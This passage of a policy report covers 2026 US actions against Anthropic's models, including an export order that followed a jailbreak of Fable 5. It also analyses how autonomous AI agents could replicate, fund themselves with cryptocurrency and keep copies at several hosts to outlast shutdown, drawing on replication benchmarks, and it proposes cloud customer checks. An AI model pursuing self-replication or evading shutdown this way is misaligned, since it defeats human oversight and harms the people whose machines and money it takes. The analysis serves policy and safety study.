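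Neither court said the Pentagon had to keep using Claude. Judge Lin's orders left it free to change suppliers by ordinary means.

The appeals court's reading could affect many other suppliers. National Law Review points out that a company selling software over the internet can usually cut off a customer who does not pay. Under this ruling, the government could treat that ability as a risk that the company will "deny" it access, and designate the company on that basis. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that any contractor could now be designated for enforcing restrictions the government disliked, even lawful ones applied in good faith.

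The scope of the surviving ban is also unclear. Contractors may not use Claude "as part of the performance of" a Pentagon contract, but National Law Review asks whether that includes an accounting system with Claude built in, or an office tool used across the company. Some contractors may decide it is easier to drop Anthropic altogether.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one covering every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) predicts that the court will probably rehear the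 case, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The California ruling may not be final either, as the government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

### The letter of 12 June

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the government were becoming interested in Mythos, a new Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had briefed officials on Mythos before announcing it in April, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

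On 9 June Anthropic released the next generation in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5, the public version, was the same model with stronger safeguards. The main safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required the company to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. US citizens and permanent residents could still lawfully use the models.

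But Anthropic could not serve them, because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time and the order took effect immediately. Anthropic therefore withdrew both models from everyone that evening. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

A developer that already knew its users' nationalities could have kept the service running for Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they now need to check nationality. Such checks would make a similar order less disruptive in the United States but also make it easier for the government to cut off only foreigners.

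On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the export controls entirely. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the letter, but at first only through Anthropic's own services. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft would follow as quickly as possible.

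By then Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the technique that prompted the order in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable future models, staff to help with testing and a "significant" amount of compute for government research. It had already worked with government testers for nearly two years, so these promises partly extended existing work. Even so, the government gained considerable influence from an order that lasted less than three weeks.

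### How dangerous the bypass was

The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's side as told by David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. In his account, the government issued the export order reluctantly, as a last resort.

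There is a reasonable argument for acting quickly. Anthropic itself thought Mythos 5 too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5 differed from it only in its safeguards. If one technique could get past those safeguards, officials might well worry that another would give hundreds of millions of users the model's full hacking ability. They could not be sure how many people would find such a technique before Anthropic fixed the weakness.

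Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed nothing special. It said the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws, which defenders do every day. The letter gave no details of the danger, and the company said it had received only verbal evidence. After two weeks of testing, it reported that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tested, including Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap version of Claude, could also write code that exploited one of the vulnerabilities.

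Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong incentive to get its product back. Its first statement also did not mention the exploit code, which the company acknowledged only on 30 June. But the government has published no evidence that contradicts the results. According to Anthropic, the government's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the comparison with other models is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers, who could have used Kimi or GPT-5.5 instead.

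The June order might also have been connected to the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth welcomed it as proof that his department had been right to throw Anthropic out, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted speculation that officials were singling the company out, but this remains unproved. The government lifted the controls soon after Anthropic fixed the bypass, which is consistent with the bypass having been its real concern.

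### Amazon's part

Sacks did not name the trusted partner, but press reports identified it as Amazon, and Anthropic later confirmed that the report came from Amazon's researchers. As Anthropic's investor, host and competitor, Amazon had conflicting interests in the outcome.

Anthropic wrote only that the government "became aware" of the report. It did not say who passed the report on or whether Amazon wanted the model withdrawn. Amazon stood to lose from a withdrawal, as an investor and because its customers lost Fable 5, but it could also have gained if those customers had switched to its own models. Afterwards, Amazon helped Anthropic review the findings, and the two companies began working with Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

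As a host, Amazon could have stopped Fable 5 only on its own machines. After the researchers' report reached the government, the resulting order removed the model from every host. Cloud companies that test the models they sell may often be the first outsiders to find a serious flaw, and they will sometimes be reporting on a business partner that is also a competitor.

### Whether using a model is an export

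The Commerce Department controls exports through the Export Administration Regulations. It normally publishes new restrictions, but it can also privately send a company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular transaction. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. According to Just Security, a restriction on all foreigners everywhere was unprecedented. Rozenshtein writes that it was also the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

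Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter's wording, which covered "sending or taking" the models out of the country and any "release" of them to a foreign national. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The dispute is over what Anthropic releases when somebody uses Claude.

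Weights are the clearest case because they are the technology itself. The government could probably require Anthropic to get a licence before giving a foreign employee direct access to the weights or copying them to a data centre abroad. But ordinary users never receive the weights. Rozenshtein adds that a rule limited to weights might have prevented some researchers from working on the problem when Anthropic needed them to fix it.

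A model's answers could also count as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled. Instructions for building one might therefore need a licence, and Anthropic would clearly be releasing them if Claude sent them to a user. This argument could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it is a weak basis for blocking a foreign customer who wants help with a spreadsheet, unless the safeguards are too poor to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. The letter also required a licence for the models as a whole, not for particular answers.

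Commerce's order therefore depended largely on treating remote use as an export. The department's lawyers could point to distillation, in which a competitor sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. A company that can copy much of a model's ability this way may not need the weights. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, use distillation to copy Claude's abilities.

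The regulations offer little support for going that far. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release. Harvard Law Review also compares a model to object code, the form of a program that computers run but people can hardly read. An expert can sometimes reconstruct the original program from object code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Distillation seems similar, since it takes great effort and recovers the technology only indirectly. Distillation would be a better reason to limit bulk use than to ban single questions.

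The two provisions cited in the letter raised further problems. The first concerns military-intelligence uses connected with certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter also applied to Canadians and Germans and did not explain what military-intelligence use the models would serve. The second authorises "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. It fits Fable 5 better, but it still applies to exports. Anthropic might also have claimed an exemption for software that is already widely available.

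The government has a respectable case that it could act in some form. Congress gave Commerce broad authority over emerging technology and has long accepted its rules on deemed exports, and courts are reluctant to overrule officials on national security. Rozenshtein found the legal framework "at least facially plausible", even though he had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Pentagon case, but Harvard Law Review called the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain". That basis is most doubtful for people who only typed questions into Claude, who were almost everyone the order affected. The House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that many of its members did not think existing law covered such use.

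Anthropic complied without waiting for a court ruling. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that a model's answers are information the government may not restrict in this way. The controls ended a week later, which makes a ruling on their legality less likely.

### What the order left in place

The Commerce Department sent one letter to Anthropic, and the models stopped on every service that offered them. The department did not need to seize any chips or instruct any cloud company. Sending the letter was much quicker than finding each data centre that ran a copy, but it depended on the weights not having leaked and on Anthropic's cooperation, which a developer outside the government's reach could have refused.

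Anthropic kept the weights of both models. It evidently kept working with Fable 5 during the suspension, because it tested the jailbreak and built a new safeguard against it. All its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, and it could run them on the idle chips. Customers lost the most capable version of Claude but could switch to an older one if their software worked with it.

The government obtained a similar result from OpenAI without an order. According to Perez, OpenAI protested but delayed the release of GPT-5.6 that summer at officials' request, under voluntary agreements. An executive order on AI that Trump had signed shortly before the Anthropic letter gave officials no power to halt a model and stated that it did not authorise mandatory approval of new ones.

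Anthropic has warned investors that the government could take similar action again, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The company does not object to the government having such a power. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei argued that officials should be able to block a model if outside assessments found its risks unacceptable, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The government issued the June order without a published standard and gave Anthropic no hearing before it took effect.

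## AI agents that could pay for their own servers

An AI agent that rented its own machines with its own money would have no company responsible for it, unlike the models that OpenAI and Anthropic withdrew in 2026. A host could still close the agent's account, perhaps more easily than usual, since nobody would sue for breach of contract. But the host would first have to discover that no person or company was responsible for the account, and by then the agent might have an account with another host.

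### What an agent would need

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) is an early analysis of the danger from AI agents that operate without human control, acquire resources, evade shutdown and copy themselves. METR found no decisive barrier that would stop such agents from earning money, expanding or hiding their chips from the authorities, and thought they might eventually do the work of millions of people. The models of 2024 could not do most of these things, so the analysis was about future systems.

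The agent would first need a copy of its model's weights, since otherwise it depends on whoever runs the model. The developer can prevent it from getting a copy by guarding the weight files. Because the files are so large, the developer can also limit how fast data leaves the building and watch for large transfers. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can block this step.

The agent would also need an income. Banks, payment companies and online marketplaces can refuse customers who cannot prove who they are. A cryptocurrency wallet avoids this check, because whoever holds the secret key controls the money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that some companies already accept cryptocurrency for computing and access to AI models. Nobody can switch off the wallet, so the authorities would have to act against the businesses that pay the agent or sell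 to it.

The agent would then have to use the money to rent servers. Cloud companies could refuse to rent to it if they checked their customers' identities, though it could pay a person to open the account. Qu and colleagues suggest that governments and companies also watch for unusual patterns of automated renting.

Finally, the agent has to survive the closure of its accounts. If it runs on one machine, the host can end it by turning that machine off, however much money is in the wallet. If it had copies at several hosts, no single company could stop it. Qu and colleagues describe this as a race: the agent persists if new working copies appear faster than hosts and authorities remove old ones. If a copy took three months to set up a successor but hosts closed the average copy after two, the agents would die out, even if the hosts never found all of them at once.

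Somebody could deliberately release an agent like this, to make money or as an experiment, and then lose interest or disappear. The law normally holds developers or operators responsible for what software does, but an agent that has copied and modified itself for years may be hard to trace back to one of them. Qu and colleagues consider giving such agents a limited legal status, so that a court could fine them or seize their funds. They would also keep the people who launched or profited from an agent liable, so that its legal status doesn't shield them.

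### What the tests have measured

The UK government's AI Security Institute built RepliBench, a set of tests that measure the skills self-replication requires. The tests cover obtaining model weights, obtaining compute and the money for it, copying a model onto new machines, and keeping access to those machines.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The strongest models did best at getting money and compute, in tasks such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing time from a cloud company. They struggled to set themselves up on new machines and stay there.

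These were simplified exercises, and the institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. If a model had a 60 per cent chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time. If its chance at the last stage was only 20 per cent, its overall success rate would fall to about 4 per cent. An agent that could retry without being caught would do better, so its chances depend heavily on how quickly someone notices a failed attempt.

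Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", the weakest grade on their scale. They had two studies from 2025, one that found signs of the ability and the original RepliBench paper, which found that models fell short of it. Neither showed a model sustaining itself against realistic obstacles without human help. The review covered only studies published by August 2025, so its rating is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

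More recent work makes the later stages look less secure. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports the first test in which models both broke into machines and set up complete working copies of themselves there. In an earlier test, an open-weight model copied itself in 70 per cent of attempts, but researchers had given it direct access to the target machine. Copying a model once is still much easier than keeping it running for months while hosts try to remove it.

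The UK AI Security Institute's list of publications up to late October 2026 includes no successor to RepliBench. It does include SandboxEscapeBench, released in March, which tests only one part of replication, whether an agent can break out of the isolated environment it runs in.

These tests all measure whether a model can replicate, not whether it would try. In 2025 the institute had no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that a model might try because staying in operation can help a system achieve almost any other goal. They add that this doesn't mean every capable system must seek power or resist being stopped. In 2026 the institute disclosed that agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. This makes it harder to assume that a model will stay within its operator's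 limits, though an unsanctioned attack isn't self-replication.

Anthropic's safety policy nevertheless gives replication less weight than it once did. The policy originally treated the ability to replicate as a reason to apply stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3. Anthropic downgraded this ability to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds in 2026.

### Agents with money of their own

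*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented attempt to make agents support themselves. Researchers in Japan released six agents onto the internet, each with a fixed budget and no assigned task except to keep itself going. Every call to the underlying language model used up some of the budget, and an agent that ran out counted as dead.

The first agent, sami, started on 27 March 2026 with $600. According to sami openlife's *Week 1* (2026), a blog post published in the agent's name, sami published 32 articles in its first week, had one piece of code accepted by a software project, earned nothing and had $499 left. At first its software woke it every five minutes to check for tasks, which used most of its daily budget until the researchers lengthened the interval.

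That week the code-hosting service GitHub banned sami's account, probably because its activity looked automated. Within hours one person set up a replacement code server, and another provided a rented machine on Amazon's cloud. Sami survived the ban because people stepped in, but a self-sufficient agent would have to survive such account closures on its own.

The agents chose what to write, looked for paid work and changed their strategies on their own when mass posting failed. They also earned their first outside income during the first 12 weeks. But people created their accounts, repaired failures and made many of the technical changes the agents asked for. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that an agent cannot yet obtain an identity, a wallet or legal standing on its own. The researchers had removed an instruction against self-preservation from the software they built the agents on,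 so the experiment shows little about how an ordinary commercial agent would behave.

Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* repeats a claim from X that five of the six agents ran out of money and only sami was still running. The article describes the agents as unsupervised, but the researchers' own account contradicts this. If the rest of the article is right, most of the agents failed even with help.

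Other projects also depend on people. Automaton is software for agents that are meant to pay for their own computers, improve themselves and copy themselves. According to its description, there is "No human operator required", and an agent that cannot pay "stops existing". But Sigil, its creator, has announced the purchase of more servers for Conway Cloud, the project's hosting service, so a person owns those machines and could turn them off.

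In Spore.fun, an experiment described in *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), each agent had its own cryptocurrency token. When the total value of an agent's tokens reached $500,000, the agent could produce two "child" agents. If the value fell too low, the agent "died" and its remaining money went to its parent. The agents' survival depended on people buying the tokens, and token holders voted on the traits of the offspring. Qu and colleagues note that most agents with their own wallets rely on selling such a token, which leaves them with one fragile source of income. Buyers may also lose interest once such agents are no longer a novelty.

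A decentralised compute market would remove one of these dependencies, the cloud company, because many owners would rent out their chips through shared software. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a system in which agents bid for chips and pay from their own wallets through automatic contracts. *SwarmHarness* (Jose, 2026) proposes a network in which agents could hire idle machines and earn credits by doing work for others.

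Both papers describe designs, and neither reports an agent that has kept itself running this way. No company could suspend an agent's account across the whole of such a market, although each owner could still unplug their own machine. A large model needs several chips with very fast connections between them, which in practice means servers in the same building, so thousands of idle home computers would be a poor substitute.

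### The monthly bill

Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding when its expected income covers the cost of running the model, other tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. If the agent runs its own copy of a large model, the chips are likely to be the largest expense.

A version of the hypothetical trillion-parameter model with published weights would, at one byte per parameter, fit on 16 Nvidia H100 chips in two ordinary servers, with some memory left for processing requests. Storing each parameter in half a byte would reduce this to one server with eight chips but might make the answers slightly worse.

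The rental price in Anthropic's May 2026 agreement with SpaceX works out at $3,846 per chip per month, or about $5.34 an hour. That price covers a mixture of chips, some newer than the H100, so the table also shows an assumed price of $2 an hour for older chips.

| Storage per parameter | H100 chips | 30 days at $2 an hour | 30 days at SpaceX's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bytes | 32 | $46,080 | $123,077 |
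| One byte | 16 | $23,040 | $61,538 |
| Half a byte | 8 | $11,520 | $30,769 |

With 16 chips, the agent would have to earn between $768 and $2,051 a day to pay the rent. Keeping a second copy at another host, in case one account is closed, would double that.

Reported earnings are far lower. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. At that rate it would earn $857 in 30 days, less than 4 per cent of the cheaper rent for 16 chips. They also cite a 2025 test in which the best agents completed only 2.5 per cent of realistic freelance projects. At $200 a job, an agent would need to complete 116 jobs a month to cover that rent, and at that success rate it would have to attempt more than 4,600. Agents have improved a great deal since then, and one that succeeded half the time would need to attempt only about 230. The same chips can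 also run many jobs at once. Finding enough customers may soon be harder for an agent than doing the work.

An agent could avoid most of this expense by paying a company for the model's answers. Qu and colleagues cite a cost of about $1 an hour, or $720 a month, for one model, MiniMax M2.5. Income from the blog posts would have covered that if it had lasted and the agent had few other costs. But the company could cut the agent off. If the model's weights are public, several companies may offer it, and the agent could switch between them as long as one would serve it.

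An agent that earned its money honestly would also grow slowly. If it earned 10 per cent more than its rent, it would need ten months to save the first month's rent for a second copy. A host that closed one account in that time would cancel the growth. An agent could earn much more from crime, and one that broke into other people's machines would pay no rent, though the owners could shut it down once they noticed.

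Some people who study the problem think it would be easier to stop agents from buying compute than to stop them from making money illegally. Others doubt this, because thousands of legitimate customers also rent single servers with eight chips.

### What published weights change

Developers of open-weight models have given up the control that Anthropic used in June, when it withdrew Fable 5 from every host in one evening. Once a model's weights are published, anyone may have a copy, and nobody has a complete list of who does. A government can order one cloud company to stop running the model, but a customer can load the same files on another company's machines or in another country. The developer can stop offering the model and ask others to do the same, but it cannot recall the files.

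Publishing a model also makes it easier to misuse. The institute's 2025 report explains that people can remove an open model's safeguards quickly and cheaply, while a developer can monitor how customers use a closed model. The report also describes benefits of open models, including more competition, wider independent scrutiny and less concentrated control.

The same loss of control protects users. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, its admirers could have kept using it after February 2026 without OpenAI's agreement. A European company that keeps an open-weight model on its own servers doesn't have to fear suddenly losing it because of a US government order.

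This protection has limits because somebody still has to pay for the chips. Commercial hosts may drop an old model that few people use, but a group of its users could then rent machines together. A thousand people sharing the 16 chips in the example would each pay about $23 a month at the lower price, if the machines could handle all their requests. Users of a closed model can't do this even if they are willing to pay.

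Open models also limit how much a government gains by shutting down a closed one. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that the leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Withdrawing a dangerous closed model may therefore keep its abilities from the public for only about half a year. The delay would still be useful if software companies spent it fixing the flaws such a model could find.

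### Whether size would give them away

The main reply to METR's argument is that a large population of rogue agents would need a large number of chips. A thousand installations of the example model would use 16,000 chips and cost about $23 million a month at the lower price. Anthropic's May agreement with SpaceX covers 20 times as many chips. The agents would have to compete for work and machines with companies that have far more of both. The more they earned and rented, the more records they would leave with payment companies and hosts.

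Without a large data centre to train a frontier model, AI agents that paid for their own servers would also be stuck with stolen or published weights, while the companies and police pursuing them could use newer models.

In the scenario *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, rogue AIs appear in mid-2026 after the release of capable open models and grow to about 100,000 instances by November. Nothing close to that has been publicly reported. If every instance had its own 16 chips, the total would be 1.6 million, about five times as many as in the SpaceX agreement. Many instances would probably share each copy of the weights, which would make the total much smaller, but even a fiftieth of it would be 32,000 chips.

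Qu and colleagues argue that central control affects how common such agents are, but not whether they can exist. They compare the agents to early computer viruses and networks of hijacked machines, which did lasting damage while still rare. One installation on 16 chips could run dozens of agents at once. It would draw about 20 kilowatts, based on the power use estimated for Amazon's large H100 cluster. That would not stand out in a commercial data centre, where the host would see only a customer who paid on time and kept two servers busy.

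## Proposals to make cloud companies check and cut off customers

A cloud company that knows only that a customer pays on time cannot tell whether that customer is an ordinary business, a rogue AI agent, or a sanctioned laboratory using a false name. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models. The department seems never to have issued a final version, but customer checks returned in November 2026 in an export rule aimed mainly at Chinese companies.

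### The rule proposed in 2024

The proposal covered companies that rent out computing, storage or networks for customers to run their own software on, as well as foreign firms that resell American capacity. It had three main parts.

The first, the customer check, would have required providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, including whoever ultimately owned or controlled it. Providers would also have had to certify their procedures each year, and Commerce could have assessed their compliance, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Mondaq (2024) reports that providers would have had a year after a final rule to set this up.

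Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer whose work could produce a large AI model useful for malicious hacking (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* notes that this definition could cover every sufficiently large model, because Commerce would have set the technical limits later. The executive order behind the proposal used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations, such as multiplying two numbers).

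Finally, Commerce could have ordered providers to refuse or restrict customers if it found that a foreign person or country was using American cloud services for malicious hacking. It could not have stopped a foreign customer from training a model merely because someone might misuse it later. The rule did not cover American customers, so it would not have applied to OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

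The proposal applied only to foreigners because it relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president control dealings with foreign persons during a declared national emergency. President Obama declared one over cyberattacks in April 2015, and it is still in force. President Trump ordered the identity checks in January 2021, and President Biden added the requirement to report AI training in October 2023. Biden's letter to Congress, published by the White House (2023), cites the same emergency.

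In 2023, before Commerce published the text, a committee of company executives that advises the president on telecommunications criticised the plan to check all foreign customers. It argued that the checks would do little against hackers, intrude on privacy and make American cloud companies less competitive. The argument about hackers is persuasive, since a hacker may need only one cheap server and a stolen identity. It is weaker against the reports on AI training, because training a frontier model takes far more computing power.

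On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, including its instruction to report AI training. A White House notice that March still listed the 2021 order among the measures taken under the emergency, so the authority for identity checks appears to have survived.

### What a provider can see

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) set out the theory behind such rules in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They argue that governments should use cloud companies as intermediaries, much as they use banks against money laundering. A few large providers serve many AI developers, and their ordinary business records show which customers use enough compute to matter. Unlike the rules proposed in 2024, the paper's scheme would cover American customers and exempt small ones.

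They give providers four roles:

| Role | What the provider has without reading customers' files | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Control of the building, the hardware and the network | Protect model weights from theft | Probably inadequate against hackers backed by a state |
| Record keeper | Names, payment details, internet addresses, chips rented and hours used | Help investigators trace a harmful model to its developer | Customers can falsify personal details |
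| Verifier | Power use, traffic between machines and how hard the chips are working | Check a customer's identity, recognise large training runs and estimate the compute used | Cannot confirm which model or data the customer is using |
| Enforcer | Control of accounts and machines | Refuse, slow down or suspend a customer | Cannot single out one model within an account |

The billing records are the hardest to fake because the provider knows how many chips it supplied. Customers can lie about who they are. They can also disguise the pattern of their calculations, though this probably makes the work slower and more expensive.

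A frontier training run has low internet traffic and a distinctive pattern of activity inside the data centre. Tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate for weeks and exchange data with each other in regular ways. Six cloud companies told Heim and colleagues that providers often already collect this kind of information to improve their services.

Software can learn to recognise such patterns. In one experiment, it told ten model designs apart with 95 per cent accuracy, using technical records from more than 3,000 jobs. But the researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, and real customers' jobs would be more varied.

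Even a 5 per cent error rate could be too high. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are training runs that it must report, and its software classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It would flag nine or ten of the training runs along with about 50 harmless jobs, so roughly five in six of its reports would be wrong. The provider could reduce the errors by asking customers to declare what each job is for and investigating only those whose pattern of computing use does not match the declaration.

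### Why a run of 10²⁶ operations is visible

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at most. In practice it spends part of its time waiting for data, so a sustained rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ is a reasonable assumption for an efficient training run. The number of chips then follows:

- 10²⁶ operations ÷ 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 86,400 seconds a day = about 2.9 million chip-days
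- 2.9 million chip-days ÷ 100 days = about 29,000 chips

Heim and colleagues give a higher figure, around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, or 5.4 million chip-days. That implies a little over half the computing rate per chip.

At the $2 an hour assumed earlier for renting an H100, 2.9 million chip-days would cost about $139 million. The 29,000 chips would need very fast connections to each other and would draw about 36 megawatts before cooling, based on the estimate for Amazon's cluster. A provider could hardly overlook a customer with these requirements, and it would know about them before training began because it would have to reserve the machines.

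Biden's order separately required owners to report any cluster with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s. A cluster of 29,000 H100s would have been under a third of that limit, but it could have finished a reportable training run in just over three months. A regulator relying on cluster reports would have missed it and would have needed the report on the training run itself.

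Inference is harder to classify. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably recognise it at a large scale, but it doesn't have to run at that scale in any one place. One copy of the hypothetical trillion-parameter model needs 32 chips, about a nine-hundredth of the training cluster. Its owner could put copies in many data centres, because separate copies don't have to exchange data. Demand for inference also rises and falls with the number of users, as it does for many ordinary online services.

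Total compute is also less informative for inference, because a small, harmless model with millions of users can use more of it than a dangerous model with a few hundred. The provider normally can't tell which of the two is running.

### Work divided among several providers

A customer can also keep a large training run below the threshold at every provider. For example, it could rent 29,000 chips from each of four companies in turn, for 25 days each, and copy the partly trained model from one to the next. Together the companies would supply 10²⁶ operations, but each would record only a quarter of that.

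Heim and colleagues suggest that providers should look at the rate of computing as well as the total. A customer renting 29,000 chips could cross the threshold for total computing in 100 days, so the provider could ask questions on the first day. But a customer could instead rent about 7,200 chips from each of four providers in turn, for 100 days each. The run would take 400 days, and no provider would see more than a quarter of the total or of the 29,000-chip rate. Using all four at once would be faster in principle, but the chips for one training run usually have to be in the same place.

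A customer could avoid a report by splitting a large computing job among several providers, much as bank customers have long split large payments into small ones. Providers could detect this by combining their records, preferably without revealing their customers to competitors. That would work only if they could tell that different accounts belonged to the same customer, so identity checks would have to cover the owners behind a company.

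A 300-day delay is a real disadvantage in a field that moves as fast as AI, and most commercial developers would rather file a report than accept it. A government trying to conceal a military project might choose the delay.

### From customer checks to export controls

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which attached conditions to the supply of chips instead of asking cloud companies for reports. The rule required an export licence for advanced AI chips worldwide, subject to exceptions, and set quotas for many countries. Data-centre operators could receive chips without individual licences if Commerce had authorised them in advance. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule aimed to give access to foreign buyers who accepted safety and security measures. The rule also put export controls on the weights of advanced models.

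The American semiconductor industry's trade association objected strongly that the rule covered a vast range of mainstream products, regardless of their use or the size of the cluster, and risked undermining American leadership (SIA, 2025). The rule's breadth supports that complaint. The new administration never enforced the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it.

This left a gap that Chinese companies had already begun to use. They could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent them in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand quickly joined the top ten importers of AI chips as data centres there began serving customers in China. Some of the chips were probably also smuggled onwards.

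The Remote Access Security Act is Congress's main attempt to close this gap. The bill would extend Commerce's export powers to "remote access", meaning a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere else, if Commerce decides that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Commerce could then write rules requiring cloud companies to check their customers, which the bill itself does not require. It would have to inform two congressional committees first, but would not need their approval. The definition is not limited to chips, so the bill might also settle the dispute over whether Commerce can restrict foreigners' use of a model such as Fable 5.

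The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a companion bill the month before. The Senate had not passed either bill by 17 November, as ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach three other chip measures to the annual defence bill (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*), but not the Remote Access Security Act. It will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

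In June 2026, two House members introduced a less demanding bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

### The November 2026 rule

The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued a rule without waiting for the Senate to act. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It also formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations.

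The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies based in China or about twenty other countries, or to their subsidiaries elsewhere. The rule also covers chips already installed, so the operator of a data centre in Malaysia needs a licence if it starts renting that much capacity to a Chinese company. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops.

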